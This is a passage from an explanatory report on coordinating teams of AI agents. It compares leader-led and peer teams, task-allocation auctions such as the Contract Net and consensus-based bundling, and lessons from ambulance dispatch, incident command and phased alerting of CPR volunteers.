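In a third setting, 17 to 52 agents each spoke for a caller to a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to free a routine patient's slot and rebook that patient. With better instructions, the teams outperformed the coordinator. Each agent was told to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on facts from another caller, such as a relative, and to finish the booking before the call ended. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinator's success rates were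 84.3% and 74.2% without the new instructions, and might also have improved with them.

A leader might not have fixed the clinic's problem. In the scenarios where a patient's details were spread across several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents were reluctant to move a routine booking.

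Appointing a lead made almost no difference in the last setting, where personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained one user's special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and allowed only a lead to place the order. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 47.4% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without any change, since a lead can overlook an unread message as easily as any other agent. When software instead blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, they honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns.

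*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) takes a principle from research on human teams that fits these results. A leader helps a team only by supplying something it lacks, and skilled members with clear tasks may not need one. The overnight teams lacked anyone to set priorities, so a lead helped a lot. A safety lead also helped the sepsis teams, which otherwise tended not to check the whole program. Naming a chief executive made little difference to Anthropic's game-building teams.

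### Leaders and teams of equals

Anthropic gives one reason to expect a leader to help. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and answers. They do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two structures directly. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same tools and the same total computing budget for teams and single agents. In one structure, a leader divided the task and combined the results. In another, agents of equal status debated until they agreed. These were the average success rates:

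| Task | One agent | Team with a leader | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% |

In financial analysis, the team with a leader outperformed a single agent by 80.8%, but the team of equals did so by 74.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing the work, which was easy because one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Across the five tasks in the table, the leader's team was one or two points ahead on two and three to five points behind on the other three.

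Planning in Minecraft went badly because the steps had to happen in order. To make a stone wall, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team with a leader gave one agent the job of researching the recipe, another the job of checking a stock of materials that everyone could already see, and a third the job of crafting. The first two jobs added little except messages. A leader also reduced success by 19.2% on a set of tasks that agents carried out by typing commands, while agents that worked separately did about as well as a single agent.

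A leader did not save effort either. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, coordination added 285% to the work of a single agent in teams with a leader and 263% in teams of equals.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, 7.8-fold among equals and 4.4-fold under a leader, which could check results before combining them. These figures estimate, from the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed the whole task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features, the larger figures did not help predict which teams would succeed.

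How well a single agent did alone was a better predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, extra agents were unlikely to improve results. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the cases used to check it. In office work, however, the team of equals did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The fixed budget also matters, because part of a team's advantage usually comes from using more resources in the same time.

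Some structure can help even when nobody leads. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports more than 25,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best results came when agents took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles. This arrangement scored 44% higher than full autonomy and, with 16 agents, 14% higher than central control. A fixed order gives identical agents the different positions they need to split up the work, and software can set that order without choosing a leader. Teams of more than 64 agents did no better than smaller ones.

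Teams can also combine the two structures, for example as several small groups. Lattimer and colleagues found that whether the same ten agents did better as one group or as separate teams depended on the task, with a difference of up to 13 percentage points.

### The costs of depending on one agent

A leader reduces the number of communication channels a team needs. If every pair of agents in a team of ten can talk, there are 45 channels, but if everyone talks only to the leader, there are nine. But every decision then has to pass through one agent. Suppose a leader needs one minute to read a report and reply, and each worker needs a new decision every 20 minutes. The leader can keep 20 workers busy. With 40 workers, each gets a decision only every 40 minutes and spends half its time waiting.

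Besides having to wait for the leader, a team depends on it to keep track of the whole plan. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of team, including ones for research, programming and web browsing, and identified the leader as the bottleneck. The teams typically failed because the leader lost track of the whole of a long task or handled uncertainty badly, not because the workers lacked the right tools.

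A leader's mistakes also reach everyone. If the leader of the drones misreads the map and believes that the bridge is empty, no drone goes there. Three drones that decided for themselves might not all make the same error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports experiments in which errors spread quickly to nearly the whole team when messages passed through a central agent, and built up more slowly when agents talked directly to each other. Kim and colleagues found fewer knock-on failures under a leader than among equals, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. A central agent can stop a worker's error by checking the work, and it can also spread an error that it fails to check or makes itself.

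A leader is also a single point of failure, meaning that the whole team stops if the leader does. An election can replace a crashed leader within seconds, but the new one may not have the plan. If the old leader kept it only in its own context, the new one has to ask every worker what it is doing, and some may be halfway through jobs that no other agent has a record of. The leader can prevent this by writing assignments to a shared file as it makes them.

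Training a model to lead can produce new problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes leaders that learned to stop delegating and do everything themselves, so their teams got no benefit from the other members. Other leaders sent nearly all the work to one helper that was slightly better than average. When the training rewarded individual messages, leaders sent more of them than the task needed.

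## Dividing tasks by auction

To divide work well, a leader has to know how long each job would take each agent. For the drones already in the air, the time a rescue takes depends on distance, wind and battery charge, and each drone knows its own figures best. In a task auction, every drone works out how long each rescue would take it and sends only that estimate, for example four minutes for the roof. The jobs then go to the drones with the best offers.

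Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, give two practical reasons for using auctions among agents that share a goal. A bid summarizes much of what an agent knows in one number, which keeps messages short, and the agents can all calculate their bids at the same time. Economists who study auctions worry about bidders who misstate their costs to get a better deal. Koenig and colleagues point out that this problem does not arise in a robot team, because one designer controls both the auction and the robots' goals. The robots don't need payments to make them bid honestly, so a bid can simply be a time in minutes.

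Auctions rely on differences between agents. The identical drones on the pad would all make the same bid for the roof, and only a name or a random draw could break the tie.

### The Contract Net

Research on auctions in artificial intelligence began with the Contract Net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, tried it out on a simulated network of sensors that mapped road traffic. Suppose a drone on its way to the hillock spots a fourth person in a tree. Under Smith's procedure, that drone becomes the manager of the new task:

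1. Announcement. The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (such as a working winch), the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. Bid. Each idle drone that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has heard and bids on the one that suits it best.
3. Award. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can accept a good one at once or wait for the deadline, and it sends the winner the details of the task.
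4. Report. The winner, called the contractor, sends the result when it finishes, and progress reports before that if the manager wants them.

These roles last only as long as the task. The same drone can manage one task and be the contractor for another, and a contractor can split its task and auction off the parts. The team therefore has no permanent leader, but every announced task has one agent responsible for seeing it done.

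A bid can contain information other than a price. In Smith's traffic example, sensors bid by reporting their positions and equipment, and each manager chose a set of sensors that covered its area.

Smith also considered what a manager should do if nobody bids. It can repeat the announcement and require an immediate answer from every agent. If all are busy, it should wait and try again, but if none meets the conditions, it should relax them. When most agents are busy, the procedure can run in reverse, with each agent announcing that it is free as soon as it finishes a job.

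### Eight kinds of allocation problem

How well an auction can do depends on the problem. Gerkey and Matarić (2004) classify task allocation problems into eight kinds in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*. The kinds differ in whether a robot can do several tasks at once or only one, whether a task can need several robots or only one, and whether the team assigns tasks only for the present or also plans a schedule.

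Three drones that each rescue one person are an example of the simplest kind of assignment problem. The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment for such problems. On a computer that was modest even in 2004, Gerkey and Matarić solved problems with tens of robots in less than a millisecond and problems with 300 robots in less than a second.

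Small changes make the problem much harder. If there are more people than drones, each drone needs a schedule. If a stretcher takes two drones, the team has to compare groups of drones, and a group's value may not equal the sum of what its members could do alone. No known method solves either version both exactly and quickly in every case.

### When the lowest bid wins first

The simplest auction repeatedly accepts the lowest remaining bid and then sets that drone and that person aside. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy, because it takes the best option available now without regard to what it leaves for later. Gerkey and Matarić found that several robot systems with very different descriptions all used this rule or a close variant. It can go wrong with only two drones and two people:

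| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Drone B | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

The lowest bid is A's 1 minute for person 1, so A goes to person 1. That leaves B with person 2, for a total of 10 minutes. If A had gone to person 2 and B to person 1, the total would have been 4 minutes.

Both drones bid honestly. A could even have improved the result by bidding 3 minutes for person 1, but it would have needed B's times to know this, and the auction was supposed to collect them.

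When problems of this kind are measured by value instead of time, the greedy result is always worth at least half as much as the best result. For example, if a rescue is worth 10 minus the minutes it takes, the greedy result is worth 9 + 1 = 10 and the best is worth 8 + 8 = 16.

The greedy rule skips a pairing in the best assignment, such as B with person 1, only if it has already used that drone or that person in a pairing worth at least as much. Each greedy pairing can block at most two pairings of the best assignment, one through its drone and one through its person. Here A's pairing with person 1, worth 9, blocks two pairings worth 8 each. So the best assignment is worth at most twice as much as the greedy one.

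The guarantee applies only when no pairing has a negative value, each drone takes one person and each person gets one drone, the team knows all the tasks at the start, and the value of one pairing does not depend on the others.

It also sets no limit on total time. If drone B needed 99 minutes to reach person 2, the greedy total would be 100 minutes, 25 times the best total of 4. To keep values from going negative, the designer could now set each value at 100 minus minutes. The greedy assignment would then have a total value of 100 and the best assignment 196, so the greedy rule would still achieve just over half of the best value even though person 2 waited 99 minutes unnecessarily.

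If tasks arrive one at a time and an agent cannot change jobs once it has started, Gerkey and Matarić guarantee the team at least one third of the best possible total value. But the result they cite applies to values that behave like distances, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Suppose the first person is worth 2 to drone A and 1 to drone B, so A goes. Then a second person appears, worth 100 to A and nothing to B. The team gets 2, but it could have had 101 by sending B to the first person and A to the second.

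### Prices that nobody pays

A different auction uses prices to find the best assignment. Each person's price starts at zero, and each drone picks the person whose value minus price is highest. If two drones pick the same person, that person's price goes up and the drones choose again.

If value is 10 minus the number of minutes, persons 1 and 2 are worth 9 and 8 to drone A, and 8 and 1 to drone B. Both drones first pick person 1. Once the price of person 1 reaches 2, A would get 7 from person 1 and 8 from person 2, so it switches. B would get 6 from person 1 and only 1 from person 2, so it stays. This is the best split. The drones pay nothing, because the prices are only a way for A to learn that person 1 matters more to B.

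Gerkey and Matarić note that auctions of this kind usually take longer than a central calculation but need far fewer messages. They suggest that teams of fewer than about 200 robots should usually broadcast their estimates and calculate the best assignment directly. An agent team of that size with a reliable network can do the same, using ordinary software to calculate the best assignment from the agents' bids instead of applying the greedy rule.

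### When each agent takes several tasks

When there are more people to rescue than drones, the distance a rescue adds to a drone's trip depends on where else the drone is going. In an example from Koenig and colleagues, a robot has one target 2 units to its left and two targets to its right, 2 and 3 units away. If it bids on each separately, it bids 2, 2 and 3. But once it is going to the nearer target on the right, the farther one adds only 1 unit to its trip, and the one on the left adds 4.

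A combinatorial auction accounts for the links between targets by letting robots bid on every possible set of them. It finds the best allocation, but ten targets make 1,023 sets and twenty make more than a million. In a parallel auction, robots bid on each target separately, all at once. This is quick but ignores the links between targets.

A sequential single-item auction sells one target per round. Each robot bids the distance that a target would add to its current route, which includes the targets it has already won, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose ten people are stranded in a row, 1 km apart, each with a drone waiting 5 km away. A parallel auction sends all ten drones, for a total of 50 km. In a sequential auction, the first winner can reach the next person for about 1 km more, so it underbids the others and serves the whole row in about 14 or 15 km.

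Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, analysed several bidding rules of this sort. Koenig and colleagues report that the total distance in a sequential auction is never more than twice the shortest possible. The proof uses the fact that a robot can always add a target by making a detour from the nearest stop on its route and back, which adds at most twice the distance between the stop and the target. The shortest set of links connecting all the targets to the robots is never longer than the best set of routes, so detours along those links add up to at most twice the length of the best routes.

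The total distance travelled can be 1.5 times the shortest possible. Suppose a robot, a target, another robot and another target stand in a line, each one unit from the next. If the second robot wins the first target, it will also win the second and travel 3 units in all. With one target each, the robots would have travelled 2 units in total. Parallel auctions have no fixed limit on this ratio.

These bounds assume that the robots know the terrain and that a trip takes the same effort for every robot and in both directions. In practice the results are usually better than the bounds. Lagoudakis, Berhault and colleagues (2004) tested an early version in simulation in *Simple Auctions with Performance Guarantees for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*. It came close to the best allocations with about a tenth of the bids a combinatorial auction needed.

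However, minimizing total distance is often the wrong goal for a rescue. In the row of ten people, the parallel auction uses more than three times as much battery as the sequential auction, but everyone gets help after 5 km of flying. With the sequential auction, the last person gets help only after 14 km or more. Robots can bid according to other goals, but Koenig and colleagues found no comparable fixed limit for the others they studied.

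### An auction without an auctioneer

All these auctions need someone to compare the bids, or a network in which everyone hears every bid. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed this requirement with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard of for each task and who made it. (Bids here are scores, so higher is better.) The agents then alternate between two phases:

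1. Each agent builds a bundle of tasks. It adds one task at a time, choosing the one that most improves its plan among those where its bid beats the highest it has heard of.
2. Each agent exchanges lists with its neighbours. If it learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards.

An agent that loses an earlier task in its plan has to drop the later ones too, because it calculated those bids assuming it would also do the earlier task. A drone that planned to visit a roof and then the house next door has no reason to bid highly for the house once it loses the roof.

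Suppose drones A, B and C can radio only their neighbours, and B is in the middle. A bids 8 for the roof and C bids 9. After one exchange B has both bids, and in a second exchange A receives C's higher bid. If the drones set off before the second exchange, A and C both fly to the roof.

Choi and colleagues proved that no task ends up in two agents' bundles, even if the agents disagree about the state of the world, because they only have to agree on the bids. If they also have accurate information, the assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. Both results require that a task never becomes more valuable to an agent as the agent's bundle grows. A score that subtracts travel distance can break this rule, since the house next door adds less travel once the drone is already going to the roof. In simulations, the algorithm settled faster and gave better results than earlier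 auction methods. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) adapted a later version, built for agents that send and receive messages at different times, to the practical problems of running in real time.

### Wrong estimates and linked tasks

How well an auction assigns tasks depends on how accurate the bids are. Gerkey and Matarić call an assignment optimal if no other would be better given everything the team knows, even if some of that information is wrong. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) shows how to calculate how far each cost can change before an auction's outcome changes.

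In the example with two drones, A's estimate for person 1 can rise from 1 minute to just under 2 without changing who goes where. The greedy rule sends B to person 2 whatever B's estimate is, 9 minutes or 99, so a better estimate of the longest time in the table would not help.

Teams can correct some errors by repeating the auction. In Koenig and colleagues' system, robots share what they learn about the terrain and auction all their unvisited targets again when an obstacle blocks a robot's route. Robot soccer teams reassign their positions about ten times a second. But if two agents make almost equal bids, small errors can make them swap tasks repeatedly, a form of livelock. Gerkey and Matarić mention a soccer team that limited this by requiring, among other things, that both robots agree to the exchange.

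Auction failures are harder to repair when tasks are linked. Gerkey and Matarić assume that tasks are independent, which they call a strong assumption. It fails if one task must come before another, or if several robots choose the same road and slow each other down. A later classification, *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, covers such cases. In *Iterated Multi-Robot Auctions for Precedence-Constrained Task Scheduling*, McIntire, Nunes and Gini handle tasks that must be done in a certain order by auctioning them in batches, so that no task has to wait for another in the same batch.

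A fixed order among tasks is easier to handle because the designer knows about it in advance. Programming agents often don't discover that one function depends on another until they are working. Two agents can each win a task at a fair price and still write parts that don't fit together, because a bid includes the expected cost of a task but not how the agent will do it.

### Lost messages and stalled winners

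Smith assumed that a lower layer of software delivered every message. If messages can be lost, a missing bid may lead the manager to choose a slightly worse drone, but a missing award is more serious because the manager treats the task as assigned while the winner is still waiting for an answer. The winner should confirm the award, and the manager should offer the task again if no confirmation arrives.

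Sequential auctions are more fragile if each robot works out the winner from the bids it receives. A robot that misses the lowest bid may conclude that it has won, and two robots then go to the same target. The bundle algorithm can correct this later because its agents keep comparing lists.

Auctions can also duplicate work. If two drones see the same person and each announces a rescue, each auction could send its own winner. As with task locks, the agents need a shared way to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same job.

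The agent that wins a task may also stall. Smith's manager can then announce the task again, though like any waiting agent, it may mistake a slow contractor for a failed one. If the manager crashes, no agent is monitoring the contractor.

Smith's rule that bids are binding causes another delay. An agent can have several bids open at once, so one drone may win two people and serve them in the order the awards arrived, even if another drone has since become idle. Smith notes that letting agents refuse awards would prevent this but would require at least one extra message per task.

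### Bids from language models

A drone can calculate its distance to the roof, but a language model has to estimate whether it can fix a bug, how long it will take and how many tokens it will use. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that the skills of language-model agents are hard to express as a single number and that their results are uncertain, which makes bids hard to compare. *IEMAS* (2026), a proposal for markets in which clients hire agents, therefore has the platform predict each agent's cost, speed and quality before the auction. The platform also considers how much of the relevant text each agent has already processed, since an agent that has processed more of it has less work left to do.

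Models also tend to be overconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that bids include an agent's past success on similar tasks as well as its own confidence.

An auction makes this problem worse because it selects for overestimates. Suppose five agents would each succeed 70% of the time, and each one's estimate of its own chances is off by a random amount, typically about 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 82%. This doesn't make the choice worse if the agents are equally good, but if weaker agents make larger errors, the auction will often choose one of them.

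*Agora* (2026) uses calibrated confidence, meaning confidence adjusted so that an agent that reports 70% succeeds about 70% of the time. If *p* is this confidence and *C* combines the agent's price and delay on a scale from 0 to 1, the bid is

*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> − *βC*.

The exponent *γ* is at most 1 and shrinks differences between high confidences, while *β* sets how much cost matters. With *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, an expensive model with *p* = 0.95 and *C* = 0.8 bids about 0.89. A cheap model with *p* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.1 bids about 0.83, so the expensive one wins. If the cheap model's confidence were wrongly set at 0.95, it would bid about 0.96 and win, but it would still fail three times in ten.

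Collecting bids also takes work. *Agora* uses one confidence query for each pairing of a task with an eligible agent, so ten tasks and eight agents can require 80 queries before any work begins. These queries add little to a long programming job but a lot to a quick search.

Agents can also bid with plans instead of numbers. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent writes a plan for the task, and the auction weighs the plan's likely cost against its value. Part of the value comes from ratings by a jury of all the agents, including the one that wrote the plan. Results got worse when the jury was smaller or when agents could not rate their own plans, so self-ratings were useful alongside the other agents' ratings.

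### Models that assign the work

Language models can also assign tasks without any bidding. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by giving models tables of costs like the one for drones A and B and comparing their answers with the Hungarian method's. Larger models found the best assignment more often. Some answers were invalid, for example because they gave an agent two tasks, left a task out or invented a lower cost. Newer models would probably do better, but ordinary software does this calculation perfectly in a millisecond, so there is little reason to ask a model to do it.

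The researchers then used a simulated kitchen, where agents had to finish as many orders as they could before the orders expired. In one set-up, each agent chose its own actions. In another, a stronger model chose every action for every agent. In a third, the stronger model wrote a plan whenever an order arrived, finished or expired, and the agents chose their own actions with the plan in view. These were the results with six agents, which ran on Llama 70B wherever they chose their own actions:

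| Set-up | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose alone | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o plans | 42 | $15.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o chooses every action | 40 | $15.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 plans | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 chooses every action | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |

Claude completed the most orders when it controlled everything, but it completed more orders per dollar when it only planned. GPT-4o completed hardly any more orders than the agents did alone, so the result depended heavily on which model allocated the tasks. Some of Claude's advantage may also come from being a stronger model than Llama, regardless of how the team was structured.

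The last experiment is the most relevant to bidding. Claude had to plan for a team that now mixed stronger and weaker models, and it had trouble working out during the game which agents were more capable. When Amayuelas and colleagues told it how often each model's actions had succeeded before, the teams completed more orders per dollar, especially those with weak members. The agents did not have to rate themselves, because Claude received their track records.

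## What emergency dispatch shows about sending helpers

Ambulance dispatchers usually send the nearest free vehicle rather than hold an auction. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of the research, calls this rule intuitive and widespread. Ambulance crews, firefighters and volunteers broadly share a goal, as the drones do, but they can still crowd one emergency and leave another uncovered. Researchers have studied both problems using records of real emergencies. Not every result applies to AI agents, because developers can copy an agent, the copies may all respond alike, and agents can exchange messages in seconds.

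### Sending the nearest free vehicle

The rule of sending the nearest vehicle is greedy, like an auction that accepts the lowest bid first. It gets help to the current caller as fast as possible but doesn't account for the next one.

Jagtenberg (2016), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, gives an example with two ambulances and two towns. Nine calls in ten come from Town 2, and an ambulance is late if it takes more than 12 minutes. Ambulance 1 is closer to both towns, and ambulance 2 can reach only Town 2 in time. Under the nearest-vehicle rule, ambulance 1 goes to a call in Town 2, and anyone who then calls from Town 1 waits too long. Sending ambulance 2 to Town 2 is better because it keeps ambulance 1 available for Town 1. Patients in Town 2 wait a little longer, but still less than 12 minutes.

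Always sending the nearest unit does not guarantee the shortest average response time. *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units* (Carter, Chaiken and Ignall, 1971) shows that the boundary that minimizes the average response time of two units may not run halfway between their stations. Suppose one unit's area is much busier than the other's, and a call comes from near the halfway line, slightly closer to the busier unit. If the busier unit goes, the next call will probably come from the area it has just left, and the other unit will have to cross the whole district. Sending the quieter unit may therefore save minutes on the next call, though it takes a few seconds longer to reach this one.

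*5.3.4 Optimal Partitioning*, part of a textbook on city services, calculates that in one imaginary city the quieter unit should take calls that are up to 0.16 miles closer to the busier one. This shift also narrows the gap between the two units' workloads from 5.2 to 4.4 percentage points of their time, according to *5.3.3 Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example* in the same book. It is unusual for both measures to improve at once, according to the textbook.

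### Keeping the rest of the region covered

A dispatcher with many ambulances needs to measure how much each one contributes where it is. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, used a standard formula for coverage, the probability that a place has at least one free ambulance within reach. If each ambulance is busy a share *q* of the time, independently of the others, a place with *k* ambulances within reach has coverage of 1 − *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *q* is 0.2, the first ambulance adds 80 percentage points of coverage, the second adds 16 and the third about 3. Of the ambulances that can arrive in time, their rule sends the one whose absence would reduce coverage least, giving more weight to places where more people live.

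They compared the two rules in a simulation of the Dutch region of Utrecht, with 19 ambulances and a call every ten minutes on average:

| Rule | Late arrivals | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest free ambulance | 5.3% | 390 seconds |
| Ambulance that the region can best spare | 4.3% | 535 seconds |

The new rule reduced late arrivals by about 18% but made the average patient wait almost two and a half minutes longer. One reason is that when no ambulance can arrive within 12 minutes, the rule sends whichever one the region can best spare, however far away it is, because the call will count as late anyway. Jagtenberg and colleagues do not claim their rule is better in practice, and they expect most ambulance services to keep the old one. A team of agents scored only on how many jobs it finishes by a deadline would have the same incentive to neglect jobs that are bound to be late.

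Part of the remaining lateness is unavoidable. Jagtenberg also calculated how many arrivals would be late if the dispatcher knew every future call. The nearest-vehicle rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as this dispatcher, and the coverage rule about 1.9 times as many. No real dispatcher can close the whole gap, but better forecasts of where calls will come from could close some of it.

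Fire services face a similar choice, because sending the closest fire engine may leave gaps in coverage for later incidents (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019).

The problem applies fully to drones, because a drone flying to the roof cannot also wait near the bridge. Sending one software agent leaves no gap if the developer can start another copy whenever a job arrives. But a new copy may have to read the project's files before it can help, so the "nearest" agent is often the one that has already read them. If that agent spends an hour on a trivial bug, a serious fault in the same code has to wait or go to an agent that hasn't read the files. The developer can copy the experienced agent with everything it has read, but each copy uses computing time and may edit the same files as the others.

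### Helpers who send themselves

A dispatcher can plan coverage only for helpers who wait for instructions, and after a disaster many do not. In a 1957 study for the US National Academy of Sciences, Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described how people, messages and supplies move towards a disaster area, which they called convergence. They sorted the people into five groups: returning residents, anxious relatives, helpers, the curious and exploiters. Only the exploiters come to take advantage of the disaster, but all five groups take up space on the same roads.

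*Converging on a Scene* (Barron, 2015), an article for emergency dispatchers, describes a volunteer who turns up with a shovel to dig out victims and people who bring food and drink that nobody asked for. Such help tends to add to congestion and hamper the rescue. Each person may be right that one more shovel would be useful, but none of them can see how many others have had the same idea.

Trained professionals also go to emergencies without being sent. After hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon, in Arlington County, Virginia, on 11 September 2001, the county's fire department took command of the rescue. The county's after-action report judged the response a success overall but listed self-dispatch as a problem, because some units and individuals had gone straight to the site without the commander's knowledge or permission. The report warned that self-dispatch makes command harder,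 puts other responders at greater risk and makes it difficult to account for everyone. Part of the building collapsed within an hour of the crash, and a commander who does not know who is inside cannot tell whether everyone has got out.

Self-dispatch also leaves gaps in coverage elsewhere. When a fire crew drives to a famous disaster without orders, its engine is no longer available at home, and its dispatcher may not know that it has left.

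Cursor's programming agents did the same when many of them rushed to fix one small error. Agents may be more prone to this than people, because copies of the same model tend to react alike to the same error message.

### How incident command responds

Fire services in California developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after wildfires in which crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. It now guides emergency response throughout the United States. Four of its rules bear on self-dispatch:

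- One commander, or a small joint command when several agencies are in charge, sets the plan.
- Each person takes orders from only one supervisor.
- Arriving helpers check in and wait at a staging area until they receive an assignment.
- Each supervisor directs only a few people. Five is the usual guide, and three to seven the traditional range.

The limit of five means that large operations need several layers of supervisors. A commander with five supervisors can direct 25 workers, and another layer raises this to 125. Ten thousand workers, about as many as the agents in OpenAI's effort on fluid flow, would need about 2,500 supervisors. A worker's report would pass through five supervisors before it reached the commander.

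The number five reflects how much a person can follow under stress, so there is no reason to expect it to be right for agents. An agent can read a report in seconds, but it can lose track of a long task, and a summary that passes through five agents may lose a detail at each step. Developers would have to measure the best number for each model and kind of work.

Checking in carries over better, and software can enforce it more strictly than a fire chief can, because a server can reject any change from an agent that has no current assignment. However, such a rule could make diffusion of responsibility worse, as in the sepsis experiment, where the coders kept to their assigned parts. In incident command, responders who notice a new danger are supposed to report it even if they aren't allowed to deal with it themselves. A developer can likewise let every agent report problems but let only agents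 with an assignment make changes.

### Volunteers alerted by phone

When someone's heart stops, waiting for an ambulance can be fatal, so some emergency services also alert trained volunteers nearby. Mattias Ringh and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Stockholm. Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial, cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015) reports that 9,828 volunteers trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) took part between April 2012 and December 2013. A system used mobile phones to locate volunteers within 500 metres of the patient. It alerted them in 46% of 667 cardiac arrests and did not alert them in the rest.

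A bystander started CPR before the emergency services arrived in 62% of cases with smartphone alerts and 48% of cases without. This is the relative increase of about 30% reported in HealthDay's *Early CPR Spurred by Smartphone Alerts Saves Lives*. Survival was also slightly higher with alerts, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that alerts make bystander CPR more common, but weaker evidence that they save lives.

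A later Swedish trial (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) tested giving volunteers different jobs. In one group the system sent most volunteers to fetch a defibrillator first, and in the other it sent them straight to the patient. A bystander attached a defibrillator in 13.2% of cases in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers in New Zealand are running a randomised trial of another solution, in which the most active volunteers carry their own small defibrillators.

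### All at once or in stages

Volunteers may be asleep, busy or away from their phones, so a dispatcher has to alert more people than the patient needs. Suppose each of five volunteers accepts with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability that none accepts is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so at least one accepts 83% of the time. On average 1.5 accept, and two or more accept 47% of the time.

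Unlike the players in the volunteer's dilemma, these volunteers do not have to guess how many others will help, because a dispatcher can count the acceptances. The dispatcher can therefore alert them in stages and stop as soon as one accepts. Suppose everyone who is going to accept does so within a minute, and the dispatcher waits that long between stages:

| Plan | At least one accepts | Alerts on average | Surplus volunteers on average | Average delay when someone accepts |
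|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five at once | 83% | 5.0 | 0.67 | None |
| Two, then the other three | 83% | 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.4 minutes |
| One at a time | 83% | 2.8 | None | 1.3 minutes |

Alerting one at a time saves nearly half the alerts and never sends a surplus volunteer. To see what the delay costs, let *t* be the minutes from the cardiac arrest to the start of CPR and *T* the minutes to the ambulance's arrival. An older study of patients estimated the chance of survival as

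1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.04 + 0.3*t* + 0.14(*T* − *t*)</sup>).

If CPR starts after 6 minutes and the ambulance takes 13, the patient has a 5.6% chance of surviving. Another 1.3 minutes of delay lowers this to 4.6%, or about ten fewer survivors per thousand patients. A delay of 0.4 minutes means about three fewer. The two-stage plan therefore avoids most of the surplus while keeping most of the speed.

Van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest*, compared such plans using the records of 29,307 alerts in New Zealand. Volunteers accepted about 18% of them. The rule in use there alerted three volunteers and then three more every minute until one accepted. These are some of the results if 30 volunteers are always within a kilometre of the patient:

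| Rule | Survivors per year | Alerts per patient | Surplus arrivals per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No volunteers | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Three, then three more every minute | 189 | 9.0 | 0.58 |
| Seven at once | 193 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| Seven at once, and one more for each refusal | 200 | 8.2 | 0.59 |
| All 30 at once | 231 | 30.0 | 4.32 |

Alerting seven volunteers at once beat the existing rule on every measure in the table. Replacing each volunteer who refused saved seven more lives a year. A refusal is useful because the dispatcher can immediately try someone else, whereas a fixed one-minute wait delays the next alert even if all three volunteers have already refused. But the dispatcher cannot rely on refusals alone, because volunteers never responded to 55% of the alerts.

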